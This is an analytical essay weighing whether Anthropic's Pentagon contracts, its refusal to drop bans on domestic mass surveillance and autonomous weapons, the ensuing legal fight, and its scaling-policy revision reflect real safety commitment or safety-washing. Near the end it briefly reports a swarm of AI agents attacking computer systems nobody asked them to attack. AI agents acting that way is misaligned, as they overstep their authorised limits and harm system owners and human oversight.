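# Anthropic's defense and intelligence work as a test of its commitment to safety

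## Anthropic's founding promise and its move into defense work

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that says it puts safety first. Its main product is Claude, a large language model. Such a model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, analyze documents and, when given access to other programs, carry out tasks by itself. US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon have used Claude since 2024. (The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.) In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use the model for every lawful purpose. In response, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and forbade defense contractors to do business with the company.

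Critics of Anthropic's defense work say the company put revenue ahead of the safety commitments it was known for. Others say that supplying a democratic government is part of its safety mission, and that it kept the limits that mattered. The Pentagon's leaders object to the limits themselves because they think a supplier should not restrict uses that the law allows.

### The company and its legal form

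Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president, led the group. The founders had left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction and about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. Anthropic called itself an "AI safety and research company" and said it would build reliable systems that people can interpret and steer.

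Anthropic had an early chance to act on its founding promise with its first model. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The company said it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a dangerous race among developers. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the lead in the market. The delay probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though the explanation for it comes from Anthropic itself.

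Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary corporation put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic, however, must balance those interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and a public benefit named in its charter, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. That benefit is to build advanced AI and look after it responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version of the charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

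Neither wording mentions military work, and the duty only requires directors to balance safety against stockholders' interests, not to put safety first. Directors could defend either signing or declining a defense contract as a fair balance, so the legal form allows them to refuse such work but does not require it.

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety, public policy, social enterprise and national security. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a competent governance body but not an AI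 safety body. If he is right, Anthropic's founding promise depends mostly on the founders' judgment.

Anthropic describes that promise differently to different audiences. In its lawsuit against the government, it argued that giving up limits it considers essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", though it had every reason to call those limits essential while defending them in court. It was more muted with investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

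### Terms of the dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit, describes three ways the company protects the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. It also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Finally, its contracts include a usage policy that prohibits customers from using Claude in certain ways.

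Anthropic built a set of models called Claude Gov for national security customers. These models have fewer restrictions than the commercial ones and come with a more permissive usage policy. The Pentagon's version of that policy has always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human intervention. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of the policy's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of the models.

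In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, cleared Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's grades for cloud systems, based on the sensitivity of the data they hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover information that is unclassified but controlled, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret.

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's products could endanger national security systems, and the Pentagon uses it to shut that supplier out of defense work. Congress created the power in 2010 because it worried about attacks on military networks. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a national security system, build harmful functions into it or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and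 terrorists as examples of such adversaries. The Pentagon invoked § 3252 against Anthropic, along with a second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Safety-washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting a company as committed to safety in order to gain trust or business, without conduct to match. Someone who thinks all military work is wrong has a reason to object to Anthropic's contracts, but that alone doesn't show safety-washing, because neither version of the charter's purpose promised to stay out of defense. Even if the founders were sincere in 2021, the charge would become fair if the company later stopped acting on its promise under commercial pressure but kept using the language of safety.

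### From first use to the rehearing petition

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

The legal fight is harder to follow because it runs in two courts. On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider ban in the district court in California. The same day, it challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of US lawsuits, describes the steps in the Washington case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) contains the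 text of an early order, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) covers the three-judge panel's final ruling.

Anthropic has since asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided that petition when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on November 20, 2026. Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

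| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude | U.S. District Court |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners | U.S. District Court |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon announces awards to four AI companies | Congressional Research Service |
| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon tells Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions | U.S. District Court |
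| January 9, 2026 | Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into Pentagon AI contracts | U.S. District Court |
| February 26–27, 2026 | Anthropic refuses; President Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | U.S. District Court |
| March 26, 2026 | The California court suspends the government's measures | U.S. District Court |
| April 8, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit leaves the section 4713 designation in force | The Volokh Conspiracy |
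| August 27, 2026 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most claims | U.S. District Court |
| September 25, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation | Defense News |
| October 13, 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | Clearinghouse |

### What would count as evidence

If revenue decided Anthropic's policies, the company would loosen its limits whenever a valuable customer asked, and the dates would show each policy change following a request. It would still refuse some requests, but only when refusing cost little revenue, as with a small contract, an easily replaced customer, or a use that nobody wants yet. It would spend little on checking whether customers obey the rules, since checks annoy customers and can reveal violations that the company would have to act on. After a dispute with a large buyer, it would offer softer terms.

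A company that holds to its limits should leave different evidence. The same restrictions would appear in all its contracts, including those with its best customers. At least once, it would turn down business it wanted, expecting to lose it. It would have some way to enforce its rules or, where it couldn't enforce them directly, would press for substitutes such as audits or binding commitments from the customer. After a break with a customer, it would offer the same terms as before.

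Evidence of this kind shows how committed Anthropic is to its limits, but not whether those limits are wise. An officer who believes only elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools could accept that Anthropic sacrificed a great deal for its two bans and still think the bans are wrong.

The two bans were in place from the start, but the Pentagon did not demand their removal until the fall of 2025. Both accounts predict that the bans would survive until then, so their survival is also weak evidence for either one, and the months after the demand are much better evidence. The ban on autonomous warfare may have been especially easy to keep. As late as April 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model in autonomous weapon systems.

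The contract alone is weak evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice by refusing. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. That is roughly 0.15% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026, though revenue was lower in February, when Anthropic refused. Anthropic stood to lose much more from the threatened penalties. Three days before his deadline, Hegseth had told the company's representatives that a refusal would bring a supply chain risk designation and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. The sacrifice should be judged by the loss Anthropic could expect when it decided, weighed against the customers and recruits it could expect to win by refusing in public.

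Several facts that critics and defenders cite fit both accounts. A company chasing revenue would sell to the military, and so would a company convinced that democracies need advanced AI before their rivals have it. The looser usage policy for the Pentagon allowed, for instance, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. That might be a favor to a big customer, or it might reflect a considered view that governments have legitimate uses for the technology that the public does not.

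In the negotiations that began in the fall of 2025, Anthropic offered to give up most of its remaining restrictions for the Pentagon and keep only the two bans. This compromise is harder to interpret. It could show that Anthropic yielded almost everything when a customer pressured it, or that it knew which limits it cared about. It would help to know whether Anthropic had earlier described any of the abandoned restrictions as essential.

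Weak enforcement is also ambiguous evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety. The U.S. District Court found that the policy for Pentagon work is purely contractual, and that Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model. That arrangement would suit a company that cared little whether customers complied. But a military customer is unlikely to let an outside supplier watch its classified work, so a company that did care might have had to choose between accepting the arrangement and declining the work. Whether Anthropic looked for other ways to check compliance matters more than its lack of direct access.

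Public statements are the weakest evidence, because a company engaged in safety-washing would say much the same things as a sincere one. The court's account of the facts deserves more weight, although much of it rests on sworn declarations that Anthropic submitted. The government had the chance and the motive to contest those declarations and mostly did not, so they are stronger evidence than a press release, but no independent investigator has checked them.

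## The argument that the safety brand gave way to revenue

In November 2024 Anthropic announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would get access to Claude through Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data analytics company that sells software to the military. Critics soon accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Futurism, a technology news site, began its story with "So much for putting safety first." Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, wrote, "Look at how they care so much about 'existential risks to humanity,'" according to Slashdot's *Claude AI To Process Secret Government Data Through New Palantir Deal*. CCStartup reported that the commentator Nabeel Qureshi asked readers to imagine telling Anthropic's "effective altruist founders" in 2021 that they would soon be sending their model "straight to the military frontlines".

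Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers disagreed about the deal. Some longtime critics of Anthropic had no objection to intelligence analysis. Others complained that the company now seemed to care only about accidental harm, such as a malfunction, and would leave customers free to do harm on purpose. They also doubted that a contract could restrain intelligence agencies if Anthropic's staff couldn't see how the agencies used the model. One skeptic expected Anthropic to permit weapons development once it became profitable enough, and thought nobody should read a usage policy as a promise.

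### Insincere, or too permissive?

These objections mix two claims. One is that Anthropic is insincere, and talks about safety to win trust but is ready to drop any limit that interferes with its business. The other is that Anthropic is sincere but its limits are too narrow, so it can keep every promise and still help a military do great harm.

*Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (Amodei, 2026) lists operational planning and cyber operations among the national security uses of Claude. Publishing this list is evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to hide its military work, but the list also shows how much Anthropic allows.

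Futrelle (2026), in *Garbage In, Carnage Out*, an essay for The Nation, argues mostly for the second claim. He writes that the US bombing of Iran, in which the military reportedly used Claude, did not breach Anthropic's contract and was "precisely what all parties signed up for". He says Anthropic sought the Pentagon's business. He also objects to Palantir as a partner because of its work with US immigration enforcement and the Israeli government.

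A company could also start out sincere and gradually give up its principles as its business grew, as Qureshi's remark implies. No single critic makes the whole case for this, but together they argue that Anthropic loosened its limits from one agreement to the next and put Claude into software that the military uses to choose targets. They add that the two bans it kept ruled out little that the military wanted at the time, and that its reputation for safety then helped it sell Claude to everyone else.

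### Looser limits with each agreement

The record supports much of this step in the argument. In 2024 Anthropic made an exception to its usage policy that let selected agencies use its models to analyze foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on malicious cyber operations and on designing or using weapons. Its later policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. In the negotiations that began in fall 2025, it offered to drop nearly all its restrictions except the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

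Anthropic was flexible even about autonomous weapons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude to launch missiles autonomously against incoming missiles. In Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company offered an exception for missile defense. People familiar with the administration said instead that Amodei told the Pentagon it should check with Anthropic in the middle of an attack. A company spokesman called that "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defense. The exception is fairly easy to justify, since the target is a missile and a human may not have time to approve each shot.

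The loosening stopped in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to give up the two bans despite the threat of penalties. A company that always gave way to valuable customers would have agreed. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He thought AI companies had a poor recent record of choosing principles over profits, and he wrote that he was "encouraged that they even have a hill" to die on, though it wasn't the one he would have chosen for Anthropic.

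The refusal does not explain the earlier concessions, though, and those fit either account of Anthropic's motives.

### Claude in targeting and intelligence software

Palantir was developing the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military identify targets, when it made its deal with Anthropic. Claude later became part of that system. The critics' best documents on Anthropic's own role come from The Intercept, which sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

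Under those agreements, the companies promised to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions, threats and plans. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a simulated situation. One stated aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

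Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in military conflict, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She said Anthropic and OpenAI were still claiming "firm red lines" long after they signed contracts to build autonomous systems. In her view, this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they put on military use.

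Goodfriend is right that the collaboration was close, but the documents support her doubts about the limits less strongly. "Autonomous systems" is a broad term that can include unarmed machines and weapons that still need human approval, and the two bans cover neither. The California court found that the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had included the two bans from the start, so Anthropic did not add them after signing. The clause about sending engineers to work alongside troops comes from OpenAI's amended contract. Anthropic's later amendments might settle the question, but the government redacted its descriptions of the work they added.

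The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, called this a conflict of interest. She said that AI developers tend to stress risks that suit them, such as an arms race or speculative threats to human existence, and that independent experts should assess the risks instead. Her objection is serious for Anthropic because it sells its safety expertise along with the model. But the Pentagon has good reason to ask a developer what its next model might do, so the arrangement is a problem mainly if nobody else checks the answers.

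The war in Iran made the criticism much harsher. US Central Command reportedly used Claude for tasks that included identifying targets. Strikes hit nearly 900 targets in the first 12 hours, according to AI Now Institute's *Iran and AI on the Battlefield*. Robert Wright, who had already written that Amodei was "not the hero we need", grouped Anthropic with its rivals in Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* that the war discredited the idea of alignment, which means making AI act in line with human values.

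Many critics connected Claude with the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) wrote that American forces killed between 175 and 180 people there, that language models had nothing to do with the targeting, and that the cause was a series of human choices over many years. If Baker is right, the strike is not evidence against Anthropic. The reports that Claude helped select other targets would still be enough to support the claim that Anthropic's technology became part of how the US military chooses what to bomb.

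### What the two bans leave out

Futrelle used Amodei's own words to argue that the bans are narrow. Anthropic prohibits mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He opposed fully autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable to run them, but said they might one day prove critical for national defense. His objection could disappear as the technology improves.

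Futrelle also doubts that human approval protects anyone. In his view it gives Anthropic a "moral buffer", since the company can blame whoever pulled the trigger. He cites a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. That was a different system under a different army's rules, but it shows that a military could obey Anthropic's ban with only a cursory human review, leaving most of the decision to the software.

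However, the Pentagon's leaders would have had less reason to fight the bans if they had excluded nothing the Pentagon wanted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle as the military tried to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

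The surveillance ban also mattered because US law lets agencies acquire large amounts of data on people's locations, web browsing and financial transactions, and AI can combine those records into detailed portraits of individuals. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic asked for contract language against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused.

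The Pentagon may have been protecting future options, or the principle that a supplier shouldn't set the rules, with no immediate use in mind. That would fit the critics' claim that the bans excluded little "at the time". But Anthropic was still refusing something its customer cared about a great deal.

Jack Shanahan used to run Project Maven, the Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage with AI that Google abandoned after employee protests in 2018. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for its position than he'd had for Google's. Anthropic's defenders can cite him as a military expert who thought the limits made sense, but anti-war critics can answer that limits acceptable to a former head of Maven don't restrict the military much.

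### Selling the safety reputation

Anthropic benefited from its reputation for safety. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, the company's promise to stop training models when safeguards fell short was a big part of its pitch to businesses and consumers. Futrelle noted that after the break with the Pentagon, the Claude app topped the charts in Apple's and Google's app stores, and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov praised Amodei as "a man of courage".

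A sincere company would gain customers in the same way, so these benefits don't show why Anthropic acted as it did. To show that it refused for the publicity, critics would need evidence that it expected the publicity to be worth more than the penalties. Because the defense contract was small, a revenue motive makes more sense if the company hoped military work would bring influence in Washington or credibility with other large customers.

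Amodei replied directly to the charge in his statement, writing that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is accurate, that is more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid. But the decision also pleased American officials who worry about China, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's view of geopolitics than of its willingness to restrain the US military.

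### The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The same day, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Critics saw a company abandoning its principles in two areas at once. Gizmodo wrote that it was hard not to read the change in light of the Pentagon's pressure.

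The change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was substantial. Under the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pause covered development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic said the 2024 version maintained its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

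Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
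- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The promise therefore no longer applies when competitors push ahead without good safeguards. Anthropic said it would instead publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as "hard commitments".

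Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological knowledge was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade other companies to act. Federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and some of the strictest security measures might be impossible without government help.

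The shared date is weak evidence that the revision was connected to the Pentagon's demands. Neither document mentions those demands. The scaling policy deals with dangers such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic left other concerns to its usage policy, which Hegseth wanted changed, so dropping the promise to pause would not have met his demand. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the revision had more to do with Anthropic's confidence in its product than with military pressure, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

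The revision is better evidence that Anthropic gives way to competition. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, gave a less critical explanation in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He thought Anthropic had gone into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities.

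Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it, acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Two days later it refused to drop the two bans, even though xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and the argument about careless competitors would have applied there too. Critics can attribute the difference to what Anthropic stood to lose, since a long pause in training could have ended its place among the leading developers. Its defenders can reply that a pause by one company might achieve nothing if others kept going, while each refusal to supply a weapon or a surveillance program at least keeps Anthropic from taking part.

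## The argument that defense work serves the safety mission

Anthropic's leaders present its military work as part of its safety mission. Dario Amodei has made most of the case in long essays. He believes that very powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, and that the world will be safer if democracies have it before dictatorships do. He wants democracies to get it from a careful company that still refuses a few uses, either because they would turn AI against democracy or because current models can't handle them reliably.

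Amodei set out the core of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, a month before Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir. He therefore didn't invent it to answer the deal's critics, though he may already have had military customers in mind.

### Why Amodei wants democracies to have AI first

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that such a model might be only a year or two away and that nobody could prevent it. He argued that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

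Amodei does not expect AI to favor freedom by itself. In 2024 he wrote that it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. In January 2026 he added that dictators need people to carry out their orders, that people are often unwilling to be as cruel as a dictator wants, and that AI could remove this obstacle. He also feared that a country with powerful AI could overwhelm any country without it, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons, and he saw no defense except AI of comparable strength.

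In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of computer chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with countries that supported it. Anthropic has made the same case. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, it listed the topics it wanted the next summit to take up, and the first was the need for democracies to keep the lead. When it announced its Pentagon agreement that July, it wrote that democracies must keep their technological leadership "to protect against authoritarian misuse".

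Someone could accept all this and still think Anthropic should lobby for export controls and leave military work to others. Amodei replied in January that democracies can answer threats from autocracies only by matching and outclassing them militarily, and gave this as Anthropic's reason for supplying defense and intelligence agencies. But the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, so it would have had advanced models without Anthropic. To justify its participation, Anthropic also has to show that it is a better supplier than the others.

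### A careful supplier instead of a careless one

In the July 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that its safety testing and "strict usage policies" made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". This was a sales pitch, but a company that really was more careful than its rivals would say the same thing.

Amodei gave the general form of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI smaller than it would be without the company, partly through a "Race to the Top" in which its good practices put pressure on competitors to adopt them. For example, when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the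 practice.

The argument is that a less careful company will take Anthropic's place if it leaves defense work, and that other companies will copy Anthropic if it stays and behaves well.

Taken alone, the claim that a careless rival will step in whenever Anthropic leaves implies that Anthropic should stay on almost any terms, including the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause. But Anthropic refused that clause in February 2026, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider. He must therefore think that Anthropic should refuse some uses even if a competitor would accept them the next day, or that a public refusal sets an example valuable enough to make up for the loss of a careful supplier.

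### Different reasons for the two bans

In January, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compared AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He found it harder to set limits on fully autonomous weapons and on AI that advises governments on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both.

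The two bans Anthropic defended a month later differ from that list. One covers surveillance, which Amodei had called entirely illegitimate, and the other covers autonomous weapons, which he had called a harder case. He did not mention propaganda in his February statement.

The surveillance ban rests mainly on principle. Amodei wrote that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", and that where it is legal, this is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, agencies can already buy personal data without a warrant. In his January essay, he also thought it would probably be constitutional for a government to record every conversation held in public, and AI could now make sense of the recordings. A promise to obey the law would therefore not remove his objection. The Next Web (2026) reported that he made the same point in emails to the Pentagon, noting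 that US law permits domestic surveillance.

Amodei also gave the Pentagon a technical reason for Anthropic's limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he warned in the emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic based its limits on how its models behave and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations. He may have framed the limits this way out of tact, since a military customer would probably accept advice about a product's defects more easily than an argument about democracy.

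Anthropic bans the use of its models in autonomous weapons mainly because current models are unreliable. Amodei wrote that the company would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, which could have helped remove Anthropic's main objection, but the Pentagon did not accept.

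Amodei also worried about who would control the weapons. Unlike soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order, a swarm of drones might obey anyone with the right password. In January he wrote that his main fear was too few "fingers on the button", which would let a handful of people run an army without anyone else's cooperation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he said he wanted autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior commanders, perhaps with an "off switch" in the hands of judges or a legal panel. He also wanted to ban their use inside the United States. But he accepted that democracies might need them against foreign enemies, and wanted allied democracies to produce enough AI-powered drones to defend one another.

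This second worry matters because better models would not remove it. It leads Amodei to set conditions for autonomous weapons, but he has not ruled them out.

### Can Anthropic claim permanent limits?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called both bans Anthropic's "red lines", but the phrase suits the surveillance ban much better than the autonomous weapons ban. Anthropic can't honestly claim to have ruled out autonomous weapons forever, and Amodei hasn't claimed that.

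Lifting the weapons ban would break Anthropic's promise only if models were still too unreliable or the safeguards did not exist. Amodei's February statement gives no standard for either. Anthropic would be judging its own product while it stood to gain from the sale, so critics would have good reason to be suspicious if it lifted the ban just as a large contract came up. The company could reduce that suspicion by publishing its standard before a customer asks it to lift the ban.

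Progress in AI strengthens the case for the surveillance ban, because a better model can infer more about each person from the same records, which increases the danger Amodei describes. New privacy laws could make the ban unnecessary, and in June Amodei called for closing the loophole that lets agencies buy personal data in bulk. But if Anthropic dropped the ban while the law stayed the same, it would contradict its main reason for having it.

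The principle behind this ban does not protect foreigners' privacy. That makes sense if the main danger is a government using AI to control its own citizens.

### Who agrees from outside

Some people outside Anthropic support parts of the argument, including the claim that democracies need advanced AI for their defense. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a leading opponent of the entente strategy, acknowledged that it was gaining support among national security, technology and AI safety experts. He noted that RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, uses the same name for it. Even some critics accept the basic premise. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough military strength to deter attack.

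Others support the limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that leading figures in AI have long had ethical and legal concerns about letting the technology make life-and-death decisions or using it to expand surveillance. An article in Deccan Chronicle (2026) connected the weapons ban to the survival of democracy. It said Anthropic's safeguards partly address the danger because they keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike.

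These people don't necessarily endorse Anthropic's whole position. Someone can want human control of weapons without wanting the Pentagon to use Claude, and a supporter of the entente strategy may see no need for a supplier to set limits. Zvi Mowshowitz came closer to judging the company itself in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that the January essay was entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and, despite his major objections to it, made him think slightly better of Anthropic. That consistency is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that made up reasons to suit each new contract would have trouble keeping them consistent.

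### Does arming democracies speed up a race?

Tegmark called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He thinks nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than humans, so a country that won the race to build it could still lose control of it. If he is right, it matters much less which country builds it first.

Anthropic replies that a large lead would make the race less dangerous. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter controls on chips could give democracies a commanding lead and avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. Amodei had argued in January that if China fell a few years behind, democracies could spend some of that time building AI more carefully and still finish first.

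This reply assumes that the lead will be long enough and that companies will use it for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Bauschard questioned the benefit of the lead itself. He found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asked how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination and how China would react to an overwhelming advantage.

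Amodei's position has moved closer to that of his critics. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow down. By then AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that democratic countries coordinate on the pace of progress and then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But he still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

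The race objection is stronger against the entente strategy than against Anthropic's contracts. Chinese planners would probably react to the US military's adoption of AI much the same way whether or not the military used Claude. Anthropic still bears some responsibility for the strategy, because the company has promoted it publicly and lobbied for the export controls it depends on.

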